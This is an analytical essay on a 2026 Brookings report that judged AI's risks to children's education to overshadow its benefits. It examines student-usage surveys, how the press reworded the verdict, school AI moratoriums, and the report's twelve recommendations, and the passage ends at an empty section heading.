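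The students who use AI most often and those who rely on it most heavily seem to be somewhat different groups. In the College Board surveys, frequent use was most common among students who had a parent with a graduate degree, at 66 percent, compared with 53 percent where neither parent had gone beyond high school. In Pew's survey, 20 percent of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, compared with 7 percent in households earning $75,000 or more. The lower-income group had only 300 teenagers, and education and income are different measures. Still, richer students may use AI for many small tasks while poorer students use it to do a larger share of their work. If so, a survey that measures only whether students use AI would miss the inequality that matters most to Brookings.

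### Surveys from 2026

CDT's figures for 2024-25 are still cited, though the AI models in use then have been superseded. In June 2026, GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) still relied on CDT's figure that 85 percent of teachers used AI. The newer evidence on students comes mostly from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology and campaigns on it.

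For its first annual census of AI use, Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent used AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. The polling company SSRS collected the answers in March through parents on its panel. Hews (2026), in *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend*, reports that 85 percent of the users used it for schoolwork or homework, or about 73 percent of all the children surveyed.

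The 86 percent matches CDT's figure for students, but the survey included children as young as 9 and asked about using or interacting with AI of any kind. The figure for chatbots alone is lower. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported in October on Common Sense Media data showing that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, rising to nearly three-quarters by age 13. The Brookings report covers everyone under 18, but none of these surveys includes children under 9.

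Another story, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026), combines two very different uses. It reports that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. That figure doesn't show how many use them for each. In Pew's survey, 54 percent used them for schoolwork and 12 percent for emotional support, so an average or total would misrepresent both.

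The research organization RAND surveyed more than 1,000 students in December 2025, and eSchool News (2026) reported rising use of AI for homework. But RAND's respondents were aged 12 to 29, so the sample mixes seventh graders with graduate students.

The survey closest to Brookings's concern is Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, published in August 2026. It reported that 70 percent of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork and that nearly two-thirds of those do so in ways that offload critical thinking. Together these figures imply that about 45 percent of all American teenagers hand some of their thinking to AI. This is much more informative than a count of users because it describes how students use AI.

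The 45 percent figure still depends on which uses count as offloading. Having AI write a paragraph clearly counts, but a student who has it summarize a chapter might be skipping the reading or reviewing it. A student who offloads one assignment a term also counts the same as one who offloads them all. The figure is therefore best read as the share of teenagers who sometimes use AI in a way that could reduce how much they practice.

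### Of 1,000 high school students

The table applies the main definitions to an imaginary group of 1,000 American high school students. Pew's figures are for ages 13 to 17, so they match this group only roughly.

| Who counts as a user | Source | Students out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any reason during the year | Laird and colleagues | 860 |
| Uses generative AI for schoolwork, even if rarely | Adair and colleagues | 840 |
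| Used AI for personal reasons during the year | Laird and colleagues | 730 |
| Has used ChatGPT for schoolwork | Adair and colleagues | 690 |
| Uses generative AI for schoolwork often or sometimes | Adair and colleagues | 570 |
| Has ever used a chatbot for schoolwork | McClain and colleagues | 540 |
| Used AI for school during the year | Laird and colleagues | 500 |
| Has conversations with AI at least weekly | Laird and colleagues | 380 |
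| Does at least some schoolwork with a chatbot's help | McClain and colleagues | 310 |
| Has sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot | McClain and colleagues | 120 |
| Does most or all schoolwork with a chatbot's help | McClain and colleagues | 100 |

Changing the definition of use lowers the number of users from 860 to 100, even though the students' behavior stays the same. Sampling error would change most of these figures by 20 to 40 students, so the definition matters far more.

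Even surveys that define AI use similarly can produce different figures. The College Board and CDT both surveyed students in grades 9 to 12 in mid-2025, but 840 used AI for schoolwork in the College Board's survey and 500 used it for school in CDT's. Much of the gap is probably because CDT's students could count homework help as personal use, while the College Board's could answer "rarely" and still count as users. Readers need the wording of the question to interpret either figure.

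### How much of the use is wide

None of these surveys asked whether students' use was narrow or wide, so the evidence is only indirect. They provide some information about which tools students use and whether adults guide them, but very little about where the material comes from or whether the tool simply supplies the answer.

Most students make some wide use of AI, judging by the tools they use. In the College Board's May survey, 84 percent of students had used generative AI for schoolwork and 69 percent had used ChatGPT for it, so about four in five of the AI users had turned to a general chatbot. Some may have told it to act as a tutor, and some may also have used a vetted product. The CDT survey also suggests wide use, since 73 percent of students used AI for personal reasons and there is little reason to think that teachers had planned much of that use.

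Students also seem to get little guidance from adults. Only 48 percent of CDT's students said someone at school had given them information about using AI, and 22 percent had heard the school's policy on using it for assignments. Schools may have improved since then, since three-quarters of the children in the 2026 census said their school had discussed what they could and couldn't use AI for. SSRS reports that just over half had learned at school how to use it safely. At home, 42 percent of the parents in Pew's survey had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. Prothero (2026), in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*, reports that nearly a quarter of children aged 9 to 17 would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult.

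A rule against AI doesn't necessarily prevent unguided use. University of Southern California researchers surveyed families in November 2025 and found that teenagers used AI for schoolwork regardless of school policy, according to psychoftech's *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*. The College Board's figures allow a rough check. In June 2025, 39 percent of school and district administrators said that students were not allowed to use generative AI. If their schools had 39 percent of the students, at least 23 percent of all students must have been using AI for schoolwork against the rules, because the 84 percent who used it and the 39 percent under a ban add up to 123 percent. But only 12 percent of AP teachers said that their school had such a ban, and that figure is too low to imply any minimum. Administrators and teachers apparently disagree about what the rules are, so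 many students probably don't know them either.

The third premise is therefore probably true of American teenagers if it means that most who use AI do so without guidance at least sometimes. Brookings makes the stronger claim that children's use is *largely* wide, which depends on how much of their use is wide rather than how many children ever use AI that way. A student who works with a vetted AI tutor every day and asks ChatGPT for a joke once a month counts as a wide user, even though most of their use is narrow. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask students which tool they opened the last few times they used AI, who set the task, whether they tried it themselves first and what they asked for. Records of conversations would be better, since students may not remember or admit how often they asked for the answer.

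The feedback loop Brookings describes also depends on how much work students hand over to AI. The 10 percent in Pew's survey who do most or all of their schoolwork with a chatbot are the most likely to enter it, although some of them may be asking for explanations rather than answers. For the 23 percent who use one for a little of their schoolwork, the loop may never start.

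## What the usage figures prove about the verdict

The usage figures don't count against the Brookings verdict, because AI could harm the children who use it, however many there are. News stories often set the figures beside the verdict, but journalists disagreed about what the figures meant. Vilcarino introduced the January 30 interview with Winthrop in Education Week by stating the verdict and then writing, "Yet the reality is that 85% of teachers and 86% of students" had used AI. The word "yet" suggests that the figures count against the verdict.

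NPR used the same CDT survey to support the report's worries. Its story, which the broadcaster Michigan Public carried, discusses chatbots that always agree with children and then cites CDT's figures on AI companions and romances. Those figures at least concern a harm that Brookings describes, although the wording of CDT's question inflates them. The Brookings authors put usage figures on their own slides, so they reached their verdict knowing that most teenagers used AI.

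### How the press worded the verdict

Journalists changed the verdict's verb, setting and limit in time. WBUR, a Boston public radio station, kept the limit but changed the verb in *Generative AI is already doing damage to young learners* (2026).

| Where the wording appeared | Verb | What the verdict covers | Limit in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, report page | Overshadow | AI "in children's education" | "At this point in its trajectory" |
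| Michigan Public, NPR headline | Outweigh | AI "in schools" | None |
| Michigan Public, NPR opening sentence | Overshadow | AI used "to educate children and teens" | "Currently" |
| Vilcarino, opening sentence | Outweigh | The risk AI poses "to students" | None |
| Roytburg, article text | Overshadow | AI in general | "Currently" |
| Piedmont Exedra, opening | Overshadow | AI in education | None |
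| WBUR, summary | Outweigh | Use by K-12 students | "At least for now" |

Leaving out that the verdict applies only to the present is the most misleading omission. Brookings's recommendations assume that people can still change how children use AI, but without that limit the verdict sounds like a permanent judgment on the technology. Piedmont Exedra, which carried a story from the education news site The 74, went further and reported that AI undermines children's development in a way its productivity advantages "simply can't" offset. The same story later quotes the researchers calling the damage "fixable".

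The phrase "in schools" in NPR's headline misplaces the risks. In the Brookings podcast, Winthrop traced them to "wild west" use, which is often unsupervised and out of school. Someone who reads only the headline could conclude that taking AI out of classrooms would remove most of the danger. But Brookings encouraged both changes by titling its own podcast with the question of whether AI's risks "outweigh the benefits for students and schools".

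Fortune left the verdict out of its headline and wrote that teachers "decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids". In the article, Roytburg attributes the closest phrase, "fast food of education", to one unnamed expert. Roytburg first writes that the report argues AI is causing a "great unwiring" of students' brains, but later describes this unwiring as something that "experts fear". Fortune republished the article in February (Roytburg, 2026, *‘Students can’t reason’*) with a new headline saying AI was "fueling a crisis in kids' ability to think". Neither headline mentions that the task force did not measure students' thinking.

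### Students, teachers and districts adopt AI separately

"Adoption" can mean that students use AI, that teachers prepare lessons with it, or that a district buys it, and any of these can happen without the others. Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026) recounts that Los Angeles school leaders were about to introduce an AI personal assistant two years ago, but dropped it after the company went bankrupt and a whistleblower raised concerns about the safety of student data. The district had chosen the product, but most of its students never used it.

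New York City now has a different rule for each kind of adoption. On September 2, 2026, in NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from its program for two-year-olds through eighth grade. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrollment. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI. The city will also review every technology product its schools use, and it plans to turn off the AI features of about 38 of them, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

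Los Angeles went further that day and barred students of every age, but not teachers, from using generative AI on district devices for the school year (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

CDT's 85 percent figure includes teachers who use AI only to prepare lessons, so it could stay the same in New York even if every seventh grader there stopped using AI in class. Neither the 85 nor the 86 percent figure measures what districts buy, which is the decision school leaders control.

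### "AI is here"

One inference from high usage is that the verdict no longer matters.

1. Most students and teachers already use AI.
2. Schools can't undo a practice that has become this common.

So it makes no practical difference whether the risks overshadow the benefits.

Educators often accept the first premise without drawing the conclusion. Marie Testa, president of the Nassau County Council of School Superintendents on Long Island, told Newsday that "AI is here, and our work is to use it thoughtfully." She also said the report's recommendations closely matched what superintendents in New York State were doing.

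The second premise is doubtful. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it a month later, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Both districts later let students use some AI tools, then restricted them again in 2026. New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the technology industry wants people to believe AI in early education is "not only inevitable, but necessary", and that the city disagrees.

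Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, gives the best reason to think a ban won't keep AI out entirely. He told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that generative AI is hard to disentangle from other software, since it is now part of some predictive text. It also helps design slides and summarizes Google searches. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with the search summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, called it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is in everything.

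Clancy is right that a partial ban can still be worthwhile. Lee thinks districts mainly intend to turn off chatbots and tools that write students' essays or solve their math problems. Brookings also worries most about this use of AI, so a ban would still serve its purpose even if students occasionally saw an AI search summary.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if nobody could reduce AI use. Most Americans travel by car, which makes car safety more important. Similarly, a school that can't keep chatbots away from its students has more reason to know which uses harm them.

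### Use as a sign of value

Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what they value, an idea called revealed preference. Applied to AI, it gives this argument.

1. Students and teachers choose to use AI.
2. People don't usually go on choosing something that does them more harm than good.

So the benefits must be larger than the risks for most of those who use it.

The College Board found high school students split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most students use AI*. Two-thirds were concerned about students relying on it too much.

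Students may use AI anyway because of grades. Rida Karim, the report's student co-author, said at the launch event that pressure to get an A and finish with a 4.0 average leads students to do "whatever it takes". If most of a class hands in essays polished by ChatGPT, a student who writes without help may learn more but get a lower grade. Everyone in the class could prefer that nobody used AI and still use it. In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), 55 percent of teachers said that students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work.

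Sometimes a school chooses an AI tool for its students, so a count of users can include many who are unlikely to recommend it. Estonia's AI Leap program gave students in grades 11 and 12 a version of ChatGPT designed to support reasoning instead of simply answering. Brookings reports that after a year the tool had a net promoter score of −27.5. The score is the share of users who would eagerly recommend a product minus the share who are unlikely to, so the critics outnumbered the enthusiasts by a wide margin. The score doesn't show that these students disliked AI in general, since some may have preferred the ordinary ChatGPT because it gave them answers.

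Revealed preference is better evidence of benefit for teachers than for students. A teacher who saves an hour on worksheets knows what the hour is worth and can usually tell whether the worksheets are any good. Estonian teachers reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative work. A 13-year-old can see that the homework is finished but can't easily tell what skill doing it would have built. Even so, teachers' use is evidence only of the benefit to teachers, while students bear most of the risks.

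### Small harms to many children

High usage can also seem to strengthen the verdict.

1. Most children are exposed to AI.
2. The total harm is the number of children exposed multiplied by the average harm to each.

So even a modest average harm matters a great deal.

A small loss of learning among many students can add up to as much as a larger loss among a few. In the imaginary group of 1,000 high school students, 860 had used AI during the year and 100 did most or all of their schoolwork with a chatbot. If each of the 860 lost 0.02 standard deviations of learning, which no teacher would notice, the total loss would be about the same as if each of the 100 lost 0.17. Both loss figures are invented because nobody has measured either one.

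But the number of users multiplies the benefits too. If N children use AI, with an average benefit b and an average harm h, the overall effect is N × (b − h). A larger N increases the size of the effect but doesn't change whether it is positive or negative. Wide exposure therefore can't show that the risks are larger than the benefits. It does mean that a mistake about them would affect many children, which is a good reason to fund research soon.

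The formula also assumes that one child's use doesn't affect other children, which is wrong when the harm is a loss of trust. If one student in a class of 30 has a chatbot write an essay, the teacher can still trust most of the work the class hands in, but not if 20 students do. This kind of harm can grow faster than the number of users, so high usage does give the verdict some support here.

### AI use outside class

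The last inference is about what a school can achieve by declining to adopt AI.

1. Much of children's AI use takes place outside class, on their own devices and accounts.
2. A school controls only its lessons, devices and networks.

So a decision not to adopt AI in class would not end children's use of it.

This is the soundest of the four. CDT found that more students use AI for personal reasons than for school. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, notes that students can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at home despite the new restrictions, and concludes that teaching responsible use may matter more than restricting it.

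A student who writes without AI for an hour at school has still practiced for an hour, even if they use AI that evening. This is the main objection to a stronger conclusion that people may draw from the usage figures, that classroom restrictions are pointless.

A school ban may still cut the wrong kind of use, reducing narrow use while leaving wide use in place. Before the Los Angeles moratorium, K-12 Dive reports, students aged 13 or older could use district-approved AI tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules. Those tools were closer to narrow use than anything on a student's own phone. If a student spent an hour a week on an approved tool and another hour asking a general chatbot for answers at home, the ban would halve the student's total use, but all the remaining use would be wide. Whether the student is worse off depends on how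 much they were learning from the approved tool, and trials of such tools have found gains ranging from none to substantial.

### Winthrop on the pace of adoption

When Vilcarino asked whether schools were adopting AI tools too quickly, Winthrop said it depended on the district. A Connecticut superintendent had told Winthrop, "My motto is go slow to go fast", meaning the district would first work out what was helpful and how to reduce the risks. A Pennsylvania superintendent was resisting AI and said, "We're going back to all primary sources."

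The Connecticut district has postponed a decision that evidence could settle, while the Pennsylvania district has chosen a way of teaching it could keep even if AI tutors turned out to work well. Winthrop called both cautious and did not say which was right.

Earlier that month, in the Brookings podcast, Winthrop predicted that parents' growing distrust would create momentum for bans. After New York and Los Angeles acted, Brookings took a clearer position in its September commentary, calling the slowdown warranted because the risks are real, districts can make exceptions for useful tools, and technology companies have lost parents' trust. New York's draft guidance on AI had drawn about 6,500 public comments. Distrust on that scale is a good reason to consult parents before buying anything, but it isn't evidence that the products harm children.

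### Arguments for a pause

In April 2026 Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against technology companies' influence on children, called for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from preschool through grade 12. Fairplay reports in *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026) that 120 organizations and 142 experts signed the call. Clancy and four others wrote the statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026). It cites the Brookings report in discussing cognitive development, dependence and inequality, although Brookings had not asked for a pause.

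The signatories' best argument is that schools should wait for evidence instead of gathering it from their own students. Companies sell AI to schools on its "potential", which the statement calls only a theory, while the long-term effects on children remain unknown. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that a moratorium might at least produce ideas for building safe products, but she would rather leave the decision to schools and communities than to very large districts.

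Fairplay overstates the evidence in places. It claims that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests than classmates who don't, even when the chatbot is programmed to hold back answers. In the Turkish trial, students with that kind of tutor did about as well as those without AI, and later trials in Sierra Leone and Britain found gains. Fairplay's terms for ending the pause also require products to "demonstrate absolute safety", a standard that no playground or chemistry lesson could meet, so the five-year pause might never end.

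The idea nonetheless has political support. *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that about half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election had pledged to seek a three-year moratorium. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) found that the push in both New York and Los Angeles had come from local groups of parents, community members and teachers.

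Some of these campaigners think New York has done too little. The city will let up to 50,000 high school students try five vetted products, with a teacher present and strict limits on time. Clancy objected that this makes the students "guinea pigs for big tech". Their exposure is small, though, since they may use Edia, a mathematics coach, for no more than 20 minutes a week, or about 12 hours in a school year. The greater weakness is that the city did not mention comparison classes when it announced the pilots. Without them, it will struggle to tell what effect the products had.

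### Arguments against withholding AI

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who now runs the technology and equity nonprofit Digital Promise, called the city's policy a "knee-jerk reaction". He told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI anyway, and that "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer."

Poorer children probably already have access to AI. In Pew's survey, teenagers from the lowest-income households were the most likely to do most or all of their schoolwork with a chatbot. They may well lack an adult who can show them how to use it without letting it think for them, and for many that adult would be a teacher. Brizard's argument is therefore stronger as a case for guided use than for access. Fairplay also appeals to fairness but expects the opposite outcome, in which poor schools rely on AI tutors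 while well-funded schools keep human teachers. Both could be right, since a school could have too few teachers and also give students too little guidance in using AI.

Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology can adapt lessons for students with special needs and those learning English, and that "we shouldn't throw that out." New York's restrictions exempt assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools for multilingual learners, which meets much of this objection. The exemptions don't help struggling students who belong to neither group. One product the restrictions affect is Amira, an AI reading program. Jared Bloom, the superintendent in Franklin Square, on Long Island, told Newsday that it had helped students who were uncomfortable reading in front of classmates.

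Timothy Eagen, superintendent in Kings Park, also on Long Island, argues that schools do students a disservice if they don't expose them to AI, because schools have a duty to prepare students for the world outside. His argument is persuasive for a 17-year-old about to start work but much weaker for a second grader, who will finish school in 2037 and will probably use tools quite unlike today's. ChatGPT is only four years old. Brookings replies that students must learn to think before they learn to use tools that think for them or with them. New York's policy broadly follows that order, with no generative AI for most younger students and two 45-minute lessons about it each year in high school.

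## What the report asks of schools and families

The Brookings report groups its 12 recommendations into three pillars. Prosper covers changes to teaching and learning that would help children do well in a world full of AI. Prepare covers the knowledge, training, plans and money that schools need to use AI well. Protect covers safeguards for children's privacy, safety, emotional well-being and development.

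| Pillar | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Prosper | 1. Change what students do in school |
| Prosper | 2. Design educational AI together with teachers, students, parents and communities |
| Prosper | 3. Use AI tools that teach instead of telling |
| Prosper | 4. Study how children learn and develop in a world with AI |
| Prepare | 5. Teach AI literacy to students, teachers, parents and school leaders |
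| Prepare | 6. Prepare teachers to teach with AI |
| Prepare | 7. Set out a clear vision of ethical AI use that keeps people in charge |
| Prepare | 8. Find new ways to pay for AI where schools can't afford it |
| Protect | 9. Design platforms for children's mental health, not for maximum use |
| Protect | 10. Regulate educational AI |
| Protect | 11. Buy technology that protects students' privacy, safety and security |
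| Protect | 12. Help families manage children's AI use at home |

Schools and districts would be mainly responsible for recommendations 1, 5, 6, 7 and 11, and recommendation 12 is about families. The others are mainly for technology companies, researchers, governments and funders. The Chinese summary contains only 11 different recommendations because it repeats the one about designing AI with teachers and omits the one about tools that teach.

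In January, Brookings asked everyone concerned to advance at least one of its recommendations over the next three years. fitzyhistory found this far too modest and called the recommendations "largely abstract". Three years is a long time for a child, since a sixth grader in January 2026 will be in ninth grade by the end. In its March brief, Brookings asks for progress on at least one recommendation, preferably several, and sets no deadline.

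Brookings also writes in the brief that the three pillars must work together, which is hard to reconcile with choosing one recommendation. A district could follow recommendation 6 by training all its teachers, then waste much of that training by buying a chatbot that writes essays on request.

### Who should act

According to the National Education Policy Center, Penuel's other main criticism of the January report was that it gives decision makers little help in choosing among the recommendations or putting them into practice, and leaves unclear who should carry them out.

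Some of the recommendations have an obvious audience. In AVID Open Access's *Brookings AI Study, Part IV*, a teachers' guide to the January report, the one about designing tools with teachers is for AI companies, the one about regulation is for governments, and the one about buying technology is for school districts. The recommendations under Prepare are much vaguer about who should act. According to the guide, governments, funders, private companies, education systems, families and communities should all work on them together.

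In a table in its March brief, Brookings marks which of eight groups should lead on each recommendation and which should support it. The groups are governments, education funders, technology companies, education systems, civil society organizations, families and community members, researchers, and students. Seven of the recommendations have one lead group, and the other five, which include AI literacy, school policy and support for families, have two.

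The table was probably new in March. The January summary lists the recommendations and nearly the same groups but doesn't match them to each other, and neither do the web page and slides. Brookings introduces the March brief as containing the report's recommendations and identifying who is best placed to carry out each one, which suggests that the second part was an addition. Penuel's review came out on March 12, and he is unlikely to have made this criticism of a report that already had such a table.

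The table answers only part of the criticism. Teachers have no column of their own, although the January summary listed educators separately. They presumably belong to "education systems", which also covers national ministries, districts and principals. When education systems are supposed to lead, a teacher and a superintendent could each wait for the other to start. Brookings writes that all eight groups have a role to play in the first recommendation, without giving any of them a particular job. The table also doesn't help a district with money for one project decide which to do first.

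### Three kinds of lesson

The first recommendation, to remake schools, is the most ambitious. Brookings traces many of AI's harms to schools that have added a powerful technology to a way of teaching that has changed little since the late nineteenth century, which one secondary school student described as "memorize, recite, forget". fitzyhistory accepts the diagnosis but asks why schools that have resisted reform for a century would change now, especially since Brookings says that AI should not drive the change. This is a strong objection to remaking schools, but it matters less for a single assignment, which a teacher can change without anyone's permission.

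Brookings wants teaching to be AI-aware, AI-assisted and, when necessary, AI-resistant. It doesn't define AI-aware, but it asks teachers to identify which parts of learning AI could most easily take over or distort, so an AI-aware lesson is presumably one planned with those parts in mind. In an AI-assisted lesson, students use AI for a limited purpose, such as getting feedback on a draft. An AI-resistant lesson relies on conversation, work with classmates and the student's own voice.

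Suppose a tenth-grade history teacher usually assigns a 1,000-word homework essay on whether the New Deal ended the Great Depression. A chatbot can write a good one in seconds.

To make an AI-aware version of an essay question, the teacher first gives the question to a chatbot and sees that the result would earn a high grade. The teacher then asks students to base the essay on six documents from class and on points their classmates raised in discussion, and to hand in their notes. A student can still photograph the documents and upload them, but cheating takes more effort, and the teacher can ask students about their notes.

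In the AI-assisted version, students write a full draft in class by themselves. They then ask a chatbot for the three strongest objections to their argument, check each against the documents and revise. A student who argued that the New Deal worked might have to explain why unemployment stayed high until the country began preparing for war. The checking matters most, because a student who accepts all three objections without checking them has let the chatbot do the thinking. Each student hands in both drafts and a paragraph about which objection changed the essay.

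In an AI-resistant version of the essay assignment, students read the documents on paper and debate the question, switching sides halfway through, as Brookings suggests for older students. Then they write the essay by hand in class. The teacher finds out what each student can do alone, but the work may take three lessons instead of one. Students also get less chance to revise, and slow writers may need extra time or a keyboard.

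The teacher can combine these versions. Presenters at a Victoria University of Wellington seminar similarly divided learning into learning without, with and about AI. They recommended learning without it especially for younger students, for essential skills like memory and analysis, and for building relationships. Where AI has a clear purpose, they would ideally bring it in at the end. In the history class, the debate and the first draft would come before the chatbot's objections. This order makes sense because students need an argument of their own before they can defend it, but Brookings cites no trial comparing the three kinds of lesson.

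AI-resistant teaching for young children can be as simple as reading aloud in pairs. One child reads while the other listens without interrupting and then asks a question. Brookings recommends this as practice in self-control, attention and working memory, which children need for almost everything else they learn.

Brookings also supports "bell-to-bell" phone bans, which last the whole school day, so that students talk to one another at lunch and during breaks. It makes an exception for schools with no other technology, where teachers would decide when students may use phones for a lesson. The only source it cites on these bans is a 2025 article in *The Economist*. A phone ban also doesn't stop students from using chatbots on school laptops. Education Week has reported on a lawsuit that blames a school-issued Chromebook for a student's mental health crisis.

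### Student audits

Brookings suggests "light-touch" audits, in which students in a class record when AI improves productive struggle and when it increases cognitive offloading, then share the results with school leaders. Bellwether's *Productive Struggle* describes productive struggle as the process in which students learn because a task challenges them and they get support and time to reflect.

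For two weeks, students in the history class could log each time they used AI, noting what they asked for, whether they had tried the task first and whether they could now explain the answer without help. The log would show the school how much of its students' use is wide, which national surveys don't show. It would work only if students could admit copying without losing marks.

Even honest students may misjudge how much they have learned, as the gap between practice and exam scores in the Turkish trial suggests. The teacher could correct for this by giving a short quiz on the same material without AI and comparing the scores with the logs. This wouldn't prove that AI caused any difference in scores, because students who copy may already be less interested in history, but it could show which habits deserve attention.

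### AI literacy

AI literacy means knowing how AI works, what its limits are, and when and how to use it. Brookings takes its definition from TeachAI, a global coalition of educators, and adds the word "holistic" to include AI's ethical, social, and cognitive effects. Students can learn this with little screen time. Young children can start with games and offline activities, and older ones can discuss a chatbot's mistakes before they use it for schoolwork.

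The brief describes several national programs, including China's, which requires at least eight hours of AI education a year from age six. The lessons cover knowledge, skills, thinking and values, and move from awareness of AI in the lower grades to creating and solving problems with it in the higher grades. Eight hours a year is about 12 minutes a week in a 40-week school year, or 96 hours over 12 years. New York's planned lessons would total six hours over four years of high school.

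Estonia also has national guidelines. Singapore teaches AI's uses and risks in ordinary school subjects, along with how to check online information and protect personal data. In India, where states have considerable control over schools, the Central Board of Secondary Education offers AI as a separate subject in grades 9 to 12.

Brookings prefers to spread AI literacy across subjects, as Singapore does. This would reach students who never choose a computer science course and teach them where they need it. A history teacher can show a class an invented quotation from Franklin Roosevelt, and a mathematics teacher can ask students to find the faulty step in a chatbot's proof. But every teacher has to know enough to do this, and when a topic belongs to every subject, it can easily happen that no teacher takes responsibility for it. A separate course is easier to schedule and check.

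Brookings also makes a good case for national guidelines: without them, a student's knowledge of AI may depend on where the student lives. The report describes what these countries teach but cites no evidence about what their students learned or whether they used AI differently afterward.

Winthrop wants students to understand that people decide how AI works. She told Vilcarino that generative AI "is not the laws of physics", since people, mostly at technology companies, spent years building it, and that young people could have good ideas about how to design it. This is useful to teach because a student who thinks chatbots have to flatter their users has no reason to want a better one.

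It is less clear that AI literacy would reduce offloading, because the students Brookings interviewed already seem to understand the danger to their thinking. fitzyhistory argues that students knowingly take shortcuts because schools keep assigning work they would rather hand over to AI and give them no good reason to do it themselves. If so, a literacy lesson will have little effect on a student with three assignments due the next morning, and changing the assignments may do more.

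AI literacy is more likely to help where students lack information. Most 12-year-olds probably don't know what a company can do with the secrets they type into a chatbot. Brookings also recommends training students to teach their classmates how to verify answers, when not to use AI and when to turn to a person for help. Students may find a warning about AI companions more convincing from a 16-year-old who has used one than from a principal.

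### Training teachers first

Teachers need training both before and after AI arrives in their classrooms. Brookings recommends that future teachers practice using AI in lessons before they graduate, and that working teachers keep learning in groups organized by subject and grade. It also recommends training that strengthens teachers' knowledge of their own subjects, so that they can check what AI produces. A teacher who writes good prompts but knows little chemistry can still hand out a worksheet with a dangerous mistake in it.

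Brookings suggests that students test lessons during teacher training. Teachers would bring draft activities, and students would tell them whether the instructions were clear and how tempted they would be to have AI do the work. Before assigning a new essay question, a history teacher could learn that students could still easily have a chatbot answer it.

Teacher training on AI often leaves out children's well-being. In the CDT survey from mid-2025, only 11 percent of teachers had been trained in how to respond if they thought a student's use of AI was harmful, according to K-12 Dive. Thirty-six percent of students reported a problem with deepfakes at school, but fewer than a quarter of teachers said their school had released a policy on them. Schools may have done more since then. They seem to have focused mostly on telling students what they are allowed to use AI for, since more children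 in Common Sense Media's 2026 census had heard this at school than had learned there how to use AI safely.

Singapore planned to offer AI training to all student teachers and working teachers by 2026 through its National Institute of Education. American teachers depend more on what their district or union can arrange. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have pledged $23 million to the American Federation of Teachers for a free training center in New York City, which Brookings presents as a model partnership. The center also covers other companies' tools, but its funders sell chatbots, so they have little reason to pay for lessons on when not to use them.

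Waiting for training is probably worthwhile, even though it delays any benefits AI could bring. The school trial with the clearest gains, in Sierra Leone, gave teachers a day of training and relied on them to lead the lessons. *Two New Reports Urge 'Human-Centered' School AI Adoption* (Toppo, 2026) describes two groups of educators, officials, researchers and students who warned that early mistakes could affect schools for years and leave big technology companies in control of schools' future. Those warnings came from small meetings, so they are evidence that people outside Brookings share its concern, but not of how likely the outcome is.

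### Written policies and more AI use

In Recommendation 7, Brookings calls for a clear vision of ethical AI use, starting with a solid policy. Its American example is guidance from Washington State's superintendent of public instruction, under which good use of AI begins with a person's own questions and ends with their reflection and edits.

This formula is easy to remember but too loose to settle many cases. A student could type the essay question into ChatGPT, read the answer, change a few sentences and claim to have followed the rule. The middle step matters most, but the formula doesn't limit how much AI may do there. A school policy would need to be more specific. It could require teachers to mark each assignment as open or closed to AI and, for open ones, to state what students may ask AI for and what they must hand in to show their own work.

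To support its advice, Brookings cites studies in which teachers and students were more likely to use AI when their school or university had a policy on it. Since its verdict is that the risks of AI currently overshadow the benefits, Brookings should defend a measure associated with more AI use, but it doesn't do so at that point in the brief.

The best defense is that a policy could change the kind of use as well as the amount. Suppose 50 of every 100 students at a school ask general chatbots for homework answers. After the school adopts a policy, the number of AI users rises to 70, but 40 of them now use AI only in the way a teacher has set. The number asking general chatbots for answers has fallen from 50 to 30. The same rise to 70 would be bad news if the 20 new users had taken the policy as permission to ask chatbots for answers too. A study that counts only users would get the same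 result in both cases.

Wide use of AI may also lead schools to write policies, rather than result from them. And students may be more willing to admit using AI once they know the rules, which would raise reported use without any change in behavior. So the studies don't show that policies are harmful, but they don't support the recommendation either. The case for a policy rests on fairness, since students shouldn't have to guess whether asking for feedback on a draft counts as cheating. A school that wants its policy to reduce wide use could run the student audit before the policy takes effect and again a term later.

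### What districts buy

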